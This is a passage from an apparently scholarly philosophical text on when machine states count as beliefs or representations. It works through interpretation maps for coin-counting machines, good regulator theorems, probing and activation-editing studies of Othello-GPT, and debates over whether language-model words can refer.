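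The test has an odd gap in that it doesn't constrain what a machine does after observing something it had ruled out. Imagine a machine with three states, which we read as being undecided, sure that a coin has two heads, and sure that it has two tails. The first toss moves it out of the undecided state into one of the others. If it is "sure" of two heads and the next toss is a tail, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because tails had zero probability under the old belief. The reading therefore counts as consistent whatever the machine does next, even though this is when we would most like to know how it deals with a mistake. Virgo and colleagues accept the gap as the weakest assumption they could make and suggest several ways to tighten the test.

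Every machine passes the test trivially if all its states are assigned the same belief, and some machines can pass only this way. If a machine with finitely many states could jump from any state to any other after any input, Bayes' rule would require all the states it might land in to carry the same belief.

### Two counters

Suppose a machine receives a signal for each toss of a coin and stores the number of heads and the number of tails. Let *h* be the coin's bias, its chance of landing heads. An obvious way to read the counts as a belief about *h* starts from a uniform prior, which treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under this reading, the machine's belief after *a* heads and *b* tails is the distribution Beta(*a* + 1, *b* + 1), a curve whose height at *h* is proportional to *h*ᵃ(1 − *h*)ᵇ.

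After 3 heads and 1 tail, the belief is Beta(4,2). Its height is 20*h*³(1 − *h*) and its mean is 4/6, or about 0.67, which is also the probability of heads on the next toss under this belief. If that toss is heads, Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by *h* and divides it by 4/6, giving 30*h*⁴(1 − *h*). This is Beta(5,2), with a mean of 5/7, or about 0.71. The machine only adds one to its heads counter, but its new state, 4 heads and 1 tail, is the one to which the reading assigns Beta(5,2). The same holds for every other state and toss, so the reading is consistent.

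Statisticians have long used this shortcut to avoid recalculating a whole curve after each observation. Virgo and colleagues worked in reverse, starting with the machine and asking which beliefs its numbers could stand for.

We chose the uniform prior, though. We could just as consistently read the machine as having started with Beta(10,10), a fairly firm belief that the coin is close to fair. After the same four tosses, its belief would then be Beta(13,11), with a mean of 0.54.

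### One counter

A simpler machine stores only *k*, the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can read it as deciding between two hypotheses, that the coin's bias is *p* or that it is 1 − *p*. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of *p* by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each tail divides them by the same amount. One tail therefore cancels one head, so the machine needs only *k*. If the odds were even at the start, they are now (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ to 1.

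Suppose *k* is 2. If the hypotheses are 0.7 and 0.3, the odds are (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so the machine is 0.845 sure that the bias is 0.7. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the odds are 2.25 to 1, and it is 0.69 sure that the bias is 0.6. Virgo and colleagues use 0.75 and 0.25, which would make it 0.9 sure. All three readings fit the same machine in the same state, as would a reading with any other *p* between 0.5 and 1. Examining the circuits more closely wouldn't help us choose between them, because each reading fits every change of state the machine could make.

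Still, not every reading of the machine works. Suppose we read it as deciding whether the coin's probability of heads is 0.7 or 0.5. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 1.4 and a tail multiplies them by 0.6, so one of each should multiply them by 0.84. But one of each returns the machine to the state where it began, so its belief can't have changed. The reading fails unless the machine was certain from the start. The first machine's uniform prior fails too, because two heads should give a mean of 0.75, and three heads and a tail should give 0.67, yet both leave *k* at 2.

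The machine with two counters can borrow all the simpler machine's readings, since anyone can subtract one count from the other. After 3 heads and 1 tail, we therefore have at least these choices:

| Hypotheses about the bias | Belief | Chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | Beta(4,2) | 0.67 |
| 0.75 or 0.25 | 0.90 sure it is 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.845 sure it is 0.7 | 0.64 |
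| 0.6 or 0.4 | 0.69 sure it is 0.6 | 0.54 |

The readings differ about the next toss, so a forecast would help us choose between them. If the machine printed "0.64", and we had reason to take that as a probability of heads, the third reading would be the natural one. A printed forecast doesn't affect the coin, so a pure observer could supply this evidence if it had some kind of output.

### Adding goals

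Virgo and colleagues call a machine together with a chosen interpretation a "reasoner". They suggest keeping the word "agent" for a machine that we can also interpret as acting deliberately on its beliefs. The coin counters do nothing to the coin, and we have not yet interpreted them as having a goal.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added both. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to describe a decision problem. It specifies hidden states, the available actions, how each action affects what happens next, and a reward for each combination of hidden state and action. A machine with outputs counts as an agent if its beliefs update consistently and its output in each of the machine's states is the best action given the belief assigned to that state. The best action is the one with the highest expected total reward, with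 later rewards counting for less.

Suppose the machine with one counter can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the next toss is heads, and it does so whenever *k* is 2 or more. If we read it as deciding between 0.7 and 0.3, and assume that tickets cost 60p, it buys exactly when it should, because the chance of heads is 0.58 when *k* is 1 and 0.64 when *k* is 2. If we read it as deciding between 0.6 and 0.4, it should never buy at that price, because the chance of heads never reaches 0.6. But the reward is part of the interpretation, and the machine never receives it, so we can assume a different price. If we assume that tickets cost 53p, the second reading works, because the chance of heads is 0.52 when *k* is 1 and 0.54 when *k* is 2. Biehl and Virgo's definition doesn't require the assumed price to be the real one, so this reading is allowed even if the shop really charges 60p.

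They also point out that a machine with no outputs can have an interpretation in which its states influence the hidden world. These "actions" exist only in the interpretation. Someone could therefore, in principle, consistently interpret the unplugged seismometer computer as believing it has some influence over earthquakes.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, tried a version closer to Dennett's, which considers only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, not its internal workings. The theorist imagines an environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and a condition for success. Interpreting the system this way is permissible if its behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once.

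Every system has some permissible reading. For any behaviour that involves no randomness, we can even imagine an environment in which it is the single best behaviour, by supposing that the slightest departure from it would ruin all hope of success. The account therefore includes cases like Dennett's lectern, which he excluded because crediting it with beliefs doesn't help us predict anything. McGregor and colleagues admit that they cannot yet say which readings are better than others, but suspect that the answer involves limits on memory and computation. A technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

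Another, more surprising result of theirs is that even perfectly rational action can be a misleading sign of what a system believes about its surroundings. Suppose that after one step there is a 90 per cent chance that a system has already succeeded and is in environment X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it has failed so far and is in environment Y, where only action B will work. Its sensors can't distinguish X from Y. Since it needs to succeed only once, it should choose B. Someone who inferred its beliefs directly from this action might conclude that it thinks it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

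This approach gives us no useful information about a machine with no outputs. Such a machine can do only one thing, so it does as well as it can in every imaginable environment. Interpretation maps are more informative because they depend on what happens inside the machine.

### Does good control require a model?

An older argument goes in the opposite direction, from successful control to the presence of a model. The cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), whose title is its conclusion. By a regulator they meant anything that keeps outcomes steady despite disturbances. They measured steadiness by entropy, which is lowest when the same outcome always occurs.

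A device sets a lamp according to the weather, to keep a room evenly lit. If on cloudy days it chooses at random between two settings that give different levels of light, it isn't the best possible regulator, because it could make the light more predictable by favouring whichever level is already more common overall. In a best possible regulator, all the settings used in a given kind of weather must therefore give the same level of light. We can drop all but one of them without making the light less steady, which leaves one setting for each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby's theorem is that the *simplest* of the best regulators always has this form. It is a model in the sense that its responses are a function of the state of the system it regulates.

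This is a much weaker sense than the title suggests. If a blackout blind keeps the room equally dark in all weathers, a regulator that always leaves it shut would qualify as a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover regulators that are equally good but more complicated than necessary, and remark that one could make their title true simply by adjusting the definitions. They nevertheless conclude that a brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator, must learn by forming models of its environment. But a list of responses, one for each situation, would satisfy the theorem without predicting anything.

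Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, used interpretation maps instead to prove a version that covers every good regulator. Beliefs in this version are sets of possibilities without probabilities. Suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19°C and 25°C, and let *G* be the set of all acceptable combinations of a thermostat state *x* and a room state *y*. The thermostat is a good regulator if *G* contains a non-empty set *R* of combinations that the thermostat and room never leave once they are in it. We can then read the thermostat in state *x* as believing that the room is in one of the states that *R* pairs with *x*. Because the thermostat and room never leave *R*, a true belief is always followed by another true one, and the beliefs update consistently. The converse also holds, so a system is a good regulator exactly when it has a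 suitable interpretation of this kind.

The model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it always "believes" that the door is somewhere in *R*. A detective who eliminates suspects until one remains is at the other extreme, and Virgo and colleagues expect most interesting systems to fall in between. They also stress that an observer has to choose what counts as the agent, what it is trying to do and how it does it.

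The theorem applies to some pure observers, although it seems to be about acting. The set *G* can include any combinations we like, so it can require the machine's own state to match the world's. A clock that corrects itself by a radio signal controls its own state but has no effect on the signal or the time. If we count a combination as good when the clock is within a second of the right time, a reliable clock is a good regulator, and we can interpret it as having a belief about the time that changes as it should.

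Control engineers have a related idea, the internal model principle, which dates from the 1970s. A device that cancels a steady hum by playing the opposite sound has to keep playing once the room is silent, even though its microphone then picks up nothing. It must therefore generate the pattern of the hum by itself. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) spelled out what a general proof has to assume. The controller must always reach its target and stay there, and once there it must run without depending on its input. To show that the controller models the environment in particular, the proof must also assume that the environment's state determines the state of everything else. They find this last assumption hard to justify, and the assumption about running without input fails for a controller that has to keep responding to noise.

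They then showed that any model of this kind yields an interpretation map. For each state of the controller, we collect all the states of the environment that go with it and treat the collection as the controller's belief. But observations make no difference in this interpretation, so the device's belief about the hum changes as time passes, whatever the microphone picks up. The coin counters' beliefs, by contrast, change only with new tosses, because the coin's bias is assumed to be constant. Baltieri and colleagues do connect the engineers' notion of a model with the Bayesian one, but their model belongs to a controller that no longer needs observations.

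### Is the count about the coin?

Interpretation maps handle error better than theories on which a state is about whatever it reliably indicates. Suppose the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. On the first reading, the machine with two counters assumes that the tosses are independent and becomes increasingly confident that the coin is fair. The assumption is wrong, because anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every toss. Virgo and colleagues left the actual environment out of their definition to allow for a reasoner that is consistent but mistaken.

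This approach has a serious drawback. If someone disconnects the coin and wires the machine to a sensor at a road junction, so that it receives "heads" when a car turns left and "tails" when one turns right, every consistent interpretation of the machine remains consistent. In the mathematics, *h* is just a number between 0 and 1, and it became the bias of a coin only when we described the example. The test compares the machine with an ideal reasoner, not with the coin. Newman's objection therefore returns in a milder form. From an interpretation we may learn something about the structure of what the machine's beliefs are about, but not which thing in the world has that structure.

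A tape recorder, which simply stores every input it has received in order, raises a further difficulty. For any prior and any assumed model, we can assign to each stored sequence the belief that Bayes' rule would produce from it. The result is always consistent, so the recorder passes as an ideal reasoner about anything we like. But the person who works out the interpretation map does all the reasoning. The coin counters are better candidates because they keep what bears on the bias and discard the rest, such as the order of the tosses. A sensible theory would probably favour them for this, perhaps by requiring the map to be easy to compute, but the 2021 definition doesn't.

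We could make the reading depend on the environment again by preferring the one whose assumed model is closest to the truth. Friston's theory of the brain does something similar when it derives a system's model from the actual dynamics of its surroundings. But if we always did this, the machine would have much less room to be wrong. For a coin with a bias of 0.55, we would read the machine with one counter as deciding between 0.55 and 0.45, and we would change the reading whenever someone swapped the coin. The machine's assumptions about the coin would then be as accurate as its circuits allowed, even if it had had little to do with coins before.

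It seems better to use the machine's history to choose between interpretations. Virgo and colleagues mention in a note that a designer's intentions or natural selection might favour one interpretation over others. If engineers built the machine to judge coins, or kept it because it judged them well, we would have a reason to say that its count is about a coin and that it goes wrong at the road junction. The kind of theory that Millikan defends would then provide most of the explanation of what the count represents. The mathematics would still help rule out some of the contents that history left open. For example, it would show that a machine with one counter can't have a belief that depends on the total number of tosses.

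So a consistent interpretation isn't enough for aboutness, but this has little to do with the machine being passive. Biehl and Virgo's agents do act, and they have the same problem, because they only have to act well in the world that their interpretation assumes. If we gave the coin counter an arm and let it toss the coin itself, we could still consistently interpret it as betting on traffic.

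## Othello-GPT: a network trained only on lists of moves

The coin counters are simple enough that we can list everything they store. Nobody can do that for a neural network with 25 million adjustable numbers, so researchers have to look inside it for states that match the world and then test whether the network uses them. They have done this thoroughly with Othello-GPT, a network that learned to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. It never received a picture or description of a board, and it had no part in choosing the games.

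### Learning the rules from transcripts

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre. Suppose black opens at E3. The white disc at E4 now lies between two black ones, so it turns black. White replies at F3, which traps the same disc along a diagonal, and it turns white again. The list of moves so far is "E3, F3", which doesn't include E4, although the disc there has changed colour twice.

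Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, which processes its input in a series of layers. Each square where a player can place a disc has its own symbol. The symbols are arbitrary, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4. After every move, the network gives a probability for each possible next move, and training adjusts the network to make the actual next move more probable.

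One version learned from about 140,000 championship games between human players. Another learned from 20 million games that a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random, so the best possible prediction was to give every legal move equal probability. The second version's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on human games and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version that Li and colleagues trained without any games that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on unfamiliar games.

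### Finding a board inside the network

Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether the network keeps track of discs like the one at E4. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network calculates on the way to its output. Othello-GPT calculates 512 of these in each layer after every move. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results, whereas a nonlinear probe is itself a small network.

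The probes classified each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares in every layer, only slightly better than on an untrained network. The best nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7%, compared with roughly 26% on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network represents the board in a simple, linear form. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), and linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert these labels to black and white, but a linear probe can't. A disc that is "mine" is black on black's turn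 and white on white's, and a weighted sum can't reverse the meaning of one number depending on another. In hindsight, the network's way of sorting discs makes sense because the same rules apply to both players. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical accuracies, rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the later ones. It also reports that a linear probe worked even on a network with a single layer.

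A network may contain information that it never uses, so both teams also edited the activations. Li and colleagues adjusted them until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed, for instance from a white disc to a black one. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If eight moves were legal, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the wrong ones and the missing ones. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edits worked just as well for boards that legal play can never produce, averaging 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without, so the predictions can't simply have come from a memorized game that fitted the change.

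In one of their examples, the next layer restored the original disc after the first edit, presumably because it recomputed the disc's colour from the moves. They therefore repeated the edit in each later layer. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply, by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations in every layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

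### How much the moves give away

Much of the board is easy to guess from the list of moves, so a probe that classifies 75% of squares correctly is weaker evidence that the network represents the board than it may seem. A square is occupied once a move there appears, and many discs still have their original colour. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) calculated how accurate such guesses can be by giving simple models a summary of each game. The summary recorded who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored every change of colour. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of new probes on the original network.

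| What the model predicts | From the summary | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 80% | 74% | 89% |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 81% | 99% | 98% |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than the summary, so it provides no evidence that the network works out which discs have changed colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" is much more impressive. The moves determine the board, so perfect accuracy is possible in principle, and this probe closes 92% of the gap between the summary's 81% accuracy and 100%.

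The nonlinear probe for black and white covers only 45% of that distance, but Garg trained it on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues used. If the summary would do about as well on their games, their best nonlinear probe covered roughly nine-tenths of it. The recalculation therefore weakens one early result, which its authors had already regarded as poor, and supports the main one.

### One board or many rules?

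As Garg points out, a summary that guessed colour changes by rules of thumb would do better than 81%. The network may do little more than this, since Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move it often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that ignores most of the discs may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board in the second half of a game still changed its predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to use both the shortcuts and the board.

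In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict each neuron's activity. In one of the later layers, trees at most four questions deep accounted for over 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical neuron might respond when one square is empty, the next along a diagonal is "theirs" and the one after that is "mine", a pattern that makes a move to the empty square legal.

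Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. Excluding the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with only 0.76% of the positions where a different pattern made it legal. The neurons clearly have specific functions, but other parts of the network can probably often perform the same functions, since the probability fell this far in so few positions.

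These rules are about the board, so they don't make it unnecessary. The first five layers appear to compute who owns each disc, and many neurons in the next two detect patterns among the discs. Local rules seem to help compute ownership too. Singh and colleagues cite an earlier study's example of a neuron that assigns B4, C4 and D4 to the opponent if someone has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. This is only a rule of thumb, since the occupied squares might not contain any trapped discs. A network with eight layers can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time, as a person would. The evidence best fits a single board that many local rules help to fill in and read, plus some shortcuts that bypass it.

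Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, provide further evidence for a single board. They trained networks on a mixture of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player can move to any square next to one of their own discs. They trained a probe on the boards of one game and used it to edit the boards of the other. The edits worked nearly as well as those made with a probe trained on the game being edited, which would be surprising if the network had learned a separate collection of tricks for each game.

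A third variant kept the rules but shuffled the symbols for the squares. The directions in the network's activations that stood for the two games' boards looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where identical directions score 1. Rotating one set raised the similarity to 0.98, while rotating random directions gives about 0.68. When the team gave the network ordinary games and rotated its activations partway through, the network predicted the corresponding moves in the shuffled game almost perfectly.

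The results also don't depend on one network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the same games. When trained on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. This is puzzling if the models keep an accurate representation of the board, because the second move should need only one more update.

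Yuan and Søgaard also aligned the models' internal states with each other, without using examples of matching states. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding and treat this as evidence against the view that a system trained only on symbols can't solve Harnad's symbol grounding problem. But Landau and Keren pointed out about similar findings that agreement between networks doesn't settle what their states represent.

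### What a structural representation needs

A network whose activations vary with the state of each square might have only 64 separate indicators, each like a thermometer. Maps seem to represent differently, because distances between points on a map match distances between places. A structural representation is a set of states that represents a domain because the relations among the states match those in the domain and the system relies on that match.

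The philosopher Robert Cummins held that a representation's content depends on its structure alone. Error arises when someone applies it to something it doesn't fit, as when a tourist uses a map of Paris to get around London. Nicholas Shea requires the system to exploit the match between the representation's structure and what it represents. One of his examples is the rat's place cells, which fire when the rat is in particular places. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, and rats appear to use these links to plan routes. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski add that the match must be a cause of the system's success, so a worse match should make the system do worse.

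In Othello-GPT, the match has to include relations between squares, which probes for single squares don't reveal. Li and colleagues plotted the directions their probes had found and saw something like the grid of the board. But an untrained network also produced a jumbled version of the grid, so the plot is weak evidence. How the network uses the states of the squares is more informative. Whether a move is legal depends on discs in a straight line, and Singh and colleagues describe neurons that combine the states of squares in such a line. The network has therefore recovered the relations that matter in the game, although the symbols it received did not indicate the layout.

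Activation edits are close to the test that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's condition requires. An edit makes the internal board differ from the real one, and the predictions then go wrong for the real game in the way we would expect from that difference. Li and colleagues also used edits to measure how much each square contributed to a particular prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always those that made the move legal.

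*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a general version of this test. On their account, a physical system carries out a computation if we can translate its states into steps of the computation, and the translation still holds when we intervene on the system. Changing the system and translating the result must give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the computation. This is stricter than the test for the coin counters, whose interpretations only had to fit how each machine responds to its inputs. Othello-GPT approximately passes the stricter test, at least for changes to one square.

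The network can be in error only if its board can differ from the board of the game it is following. Probes find more mistakes late in the game, though some of these may be the probes' own errors. Chawla and colleagues' mixed networks provide a better case. A list of moves may be legal in both ordinary Othello and a variant but lead to different boards. If the game is the variant and the network applies the rules of ordinary Othello, it will assign some discs to the wrong player even though it received every move correctly. The researchers found that a network settles on one game early when the two differ sharply, and that editing its middle layers could switch the rules it applied to an ambiguous list.

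To call the wrong board an error, we also need reason to think that the network's states are supposed to match the actual one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, endorse an argument that training supplies this reason, because it selects states much as natural selection does on Millikan's theory. The argument works fairly well here, since training kept the states because they helped to predict moves, and they helped because they matched the board. But training penalised only bad predictions of moves, so it did nothing to correct a disc with the wrong owner if that made no difference to the predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest something similar as one possible reason the network's representation of the board becomes less accurate late in the game.

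### A board, or patterns in lists?

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content. Probes and edits identify Othello-GPT's vehicles very well, but someone could still say that their content is patterns in lists of moves, not discs.

A definition from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, makes this objection more precise by separating the world from the data. Let *w* be a state of the world, such as a game in progress. An observation function *α* turns it into data, here the list of moves, and the network's first layers, *f*, turn the data into activations. Let *φ*(*w*) be a simplified description of the world, such as the owner of each disc. The network contains a world model if there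 is a simple function *g*, such as a linear probe, for which

*g*(*f*(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*)

at least approximately. The description *φ* must be simple too, because otherwise we could define it to fit any network.

The definition adds further conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could extract the same description directly from the data. Garg's comparison comes close to testing this, and the network passes when the description uses "mine" and "theirs". The model is "emergent" only if no simple function could recover the description from the network's output. Othello-GPT very probably meets this condition, since different boards can allow the same moves. The model is "causal" if it helps to determine the output, and the edits show that it does. The 2025 paper nevertheless describes Othello-GPT as using "a variety of brittle heuristics"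 alongside its world model.

It is still hard to say that the network's states are about the world and not the data, because in ordinary Othello the list of moves determines the board. Dretske's bacteria can be moved to the other hemisphere, where magnetic north no longer leads to oxygen-poor water, but the same moves in ordinary Othello produce the same board anywhere. The nearest equivalent is to change the rules. In the mixed networks, an edit can change which rules the network applies while the list stays the same, so at least some of the network's states do more than record the list.

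Someone could argue that the states represent patterns in which moves tend to follow which, rather than the board. On Dennett's account of real patterns, this view hardly differs from saying that the network represents the board. Without mentioning the board, the condition that E4 is "mine" becomes an enormous list of move sequences with nothing obvious in common. The short way to describe the pattern is to say where the discs are and who owns them.

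A program generated the 20 million random games by keeping track of the discs, without a physical board. People can also play by post and agree that E4 is white without sharing a board, so a position in Othello is in some ways more like a number than like a cat. This makes Othello-GPT a relatively easy case, because Chalmers argued that a thinker without senses could think about arithmetic, and a network might represent an abstract position in much the same way. The network's structure couldn't single out one wooden board from all the others, which is a form of Newman's objection. If its states are ever about the board in a particular tournament, this is because people wrote down the moves from that board and gave them to the network.

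### Learning from other people's moves

Othello-GPT learned passively, and it acquired an accurate model of something its data never showed. So a system doesn't always have to act to learn such a model. But the conditions were unusually good. The transcripts contained no mistakes and left nothing out, the rules never changed within a game, and there were 20 million examples of a fairly simple world.

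Every move was also an intervention by somebody else. A network trained on random games is rather like someone studying the records of a huge randomised experiment. Its training data show which moves become legal after a disc lands on E3, whatever moves came before. Such data are much more informative than readings from a barometer that nobody ever touches.

Random moves may not be essential, however, since the version trained on human games also did well. In Yuan and Søgaard's tests, a GPT-2 model trained from scratch on all the human games made illegal moves 5.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 200,000 random games. But each model was tested on the kind of games it was trained on, and human games may be more alike, so this doesn't show that expert play teaches the rules better.

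Unlike a Weather Watcher, Othello-GPT has behaviour, because it outputs a probability for every move. During training it was still a pure observer, like the computer that forecasts rain. It stops being a pure observer if someone lets it play, because its own moves then enter the list it reads.

The researchers needed the network's outputs to judge the effects of their edits, but it is less clear that the board needs the outputs to be a representation. If an engineer removed the final step that turns activations into probabilities, the earlier layers would still compute the same board, and editing it would still affect the neurons that detect legal moves. Papineau would still require the series to end in action, and Bickhard would require the network to detect its own errors, however well its board matches the real one.

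## Language models trained on text: can their words refer?

Large language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of ordinary writing, one word or piece of a word at a time. This writing is a much looser record of the world than an Othello transcript is of the board. The trained models can produce sensible paragraphs about apples, Paris or enriched uranium. Whether the word "apple" in those paragraphs refers to apples is a different question from whether anything inside the model is about apples. For example, the word "Paris" in a printed encyclopedia refers to Paris, although no state of the book is a thought about the city.

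### Talking about apples without senses

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam describes an ant that crawls across some sand and happens to leave a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw anyone, so Putnam concludes that the line doesn't depict him. He then imagines a machine that converses as well as a person but has no senses or limbs, and no program for using them. It can chat about apples but can't recognise or buy one. Putnam holds that its remarks refer to apples no more than the ant's line refers to Churchill.

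In his view, the machine lacks two kinds of rules that speakers have. One kind leads from seeing an apple to saying so, and the other from saying "I'll buy some apples" to buying them. He admits that the machine has some causal connection with apples, because the people who built it have seen them. But he thinks this connection is too weak, since the machine would keep talking the same way even if every apple vanished.

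Putnam argued that a machine that only exchanges text does not refer to apples, partly because it would go on talking about them in the same way if they ceased to exist. So would a sailor who was alone at sea when they disappeared. She would find out when she reached port, and a language model would change if engineers trained it again on later writing. A model is also more closely connected to apples than the machine Putnam described, because its parameters depend on many sentences by people who have grown, priced and eaten them. His stronger argument is that the machine lacks rules for getting from experience to words and from words to action. A model that has only learned to predict text lacks both too.

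Davidson argued that reference depends on other people as well as on the senses. Suppose a child says "table" whenever there is a table nearby. The word might be about the table, the light from it or the pattern on the child's retina. Dretske and Strawson were troubled by the same problem, that a response has several causes and any of them could be what it is about. Davidson's solution, which he called triangulation, adds a second person. A parent also sees the table, and notices that the child responds to it much as the parent does. If we trace the causes of both responses, the two causal chains meet at the table and not at anybody's retina. The parent can also object when the child says "table" in front of a bench, which lets the child learn that a word can seem right and still be wrong. Davidson concluded that a creature that had never communicated with another about a shared world would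 have no thoughts.

Triangulation can pick out one cause among many, but it is less clear why it requires a second speaker. A single creature could also identify the table as the common cause of what it sees and what it touches. If Davidson is right, though, it is hard to see how the words of a model that has only read could refer, because nobody has ever looked at a table with it. The people who wrote its training text learned their first words in the company of other speakers.

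### Dictionaries and undersea cables

In 1990, Harnad described someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them stands for. The symbol grounding problem is how the symbols in a computer could mean something in themselves if the computer handles them only by their shapes. Harnad's solution was to connect some of the symbols with the senses. People can then learn other words from descriptions, but he thinks they can't learn every word that way.

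Language models process words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the characters in a dictionary. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that relating lists of numbers to each other doesn't obviously connect any of them with the world. They named this new form of Harnad's problem the vector grounding problem.

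The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem in 2020 with an octopus. Two English speakers on separate desert islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller said the octopus wouldn't know what "coconut" means, because it has never been able to connect the word with coconuts.

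They also predicted that somebody would discover the octopus's deception, because it would have no useful answer if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Current models often answer such questions plausibly, so Coelho Mollo and Millière changed the story to one in which the castaways may never notice. This makes the example a fairer picture of a language model but weakens the argument, because the new story has no prediction that people could check and relies instead, like Searle's room, on our feeling that something must be missing.

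*The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues more explicitly that the same words can express different things, so a speaker's intentions must determine which is meant, and that language models have no such intentions. The claim that intentions are needed is doubtful. If somebody says that the bank has raised its interest rates, the rest of the sentence is enough to rule out a river bank. A model's internal state for "bank" also varies with the surrounding words and affects what the model outputs next. That state may not be an intention, but it helps distinguish the word's meanings, which is what the argument requires intentions for.

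### Inheriting a name

One way for a model's words to refer without direct contact is to inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. *Babbling Stochastic Parrots* (Koch, 2025) bases this idea on Kripke's theory of names. Suppose Martha has lived in isolation for years and has never heard of Barack Obama until a conspiracy theorist makes a false claim to her about his birthplace. She knows nothing true about him that would distinguish him from anyone else, but if she asks whether Obama is still alive, she is asking about him. According to Kripke, this is because a chain of speakers connects her use of the name to the occasion when his parents gave it to him.

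Kripke added that, to join the chain, a learner must intend to use the name for whoever the previous speaker meant. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I'm not talking about the emperor when I call the aardvark. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions. He says the intention serves to make later uses of a name continue earlier ones, and that a language model's design does this instead, because engineers build the model to use words as its training text uses them. Names in its output therefore refer to the people they usually refer to. By contrast, if a random letter generator happened to print "Kripke was a philosopher", its output would refer to nobody.

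This account gives sensible results when a model makes things up. If a model cites a study by a scientist it has invented, no chain leads back to anyone, so the name refers to nobody, even if someone happens to have that name. Cases of confusion are harder. If a model mixes up two people called Michael Jordan, training has made its use of the name resemble that of other people, who were not all talking about the same man. People also mix up namesakes, and such confusion is hardly a reason to deny that names in a model's output ever refer.

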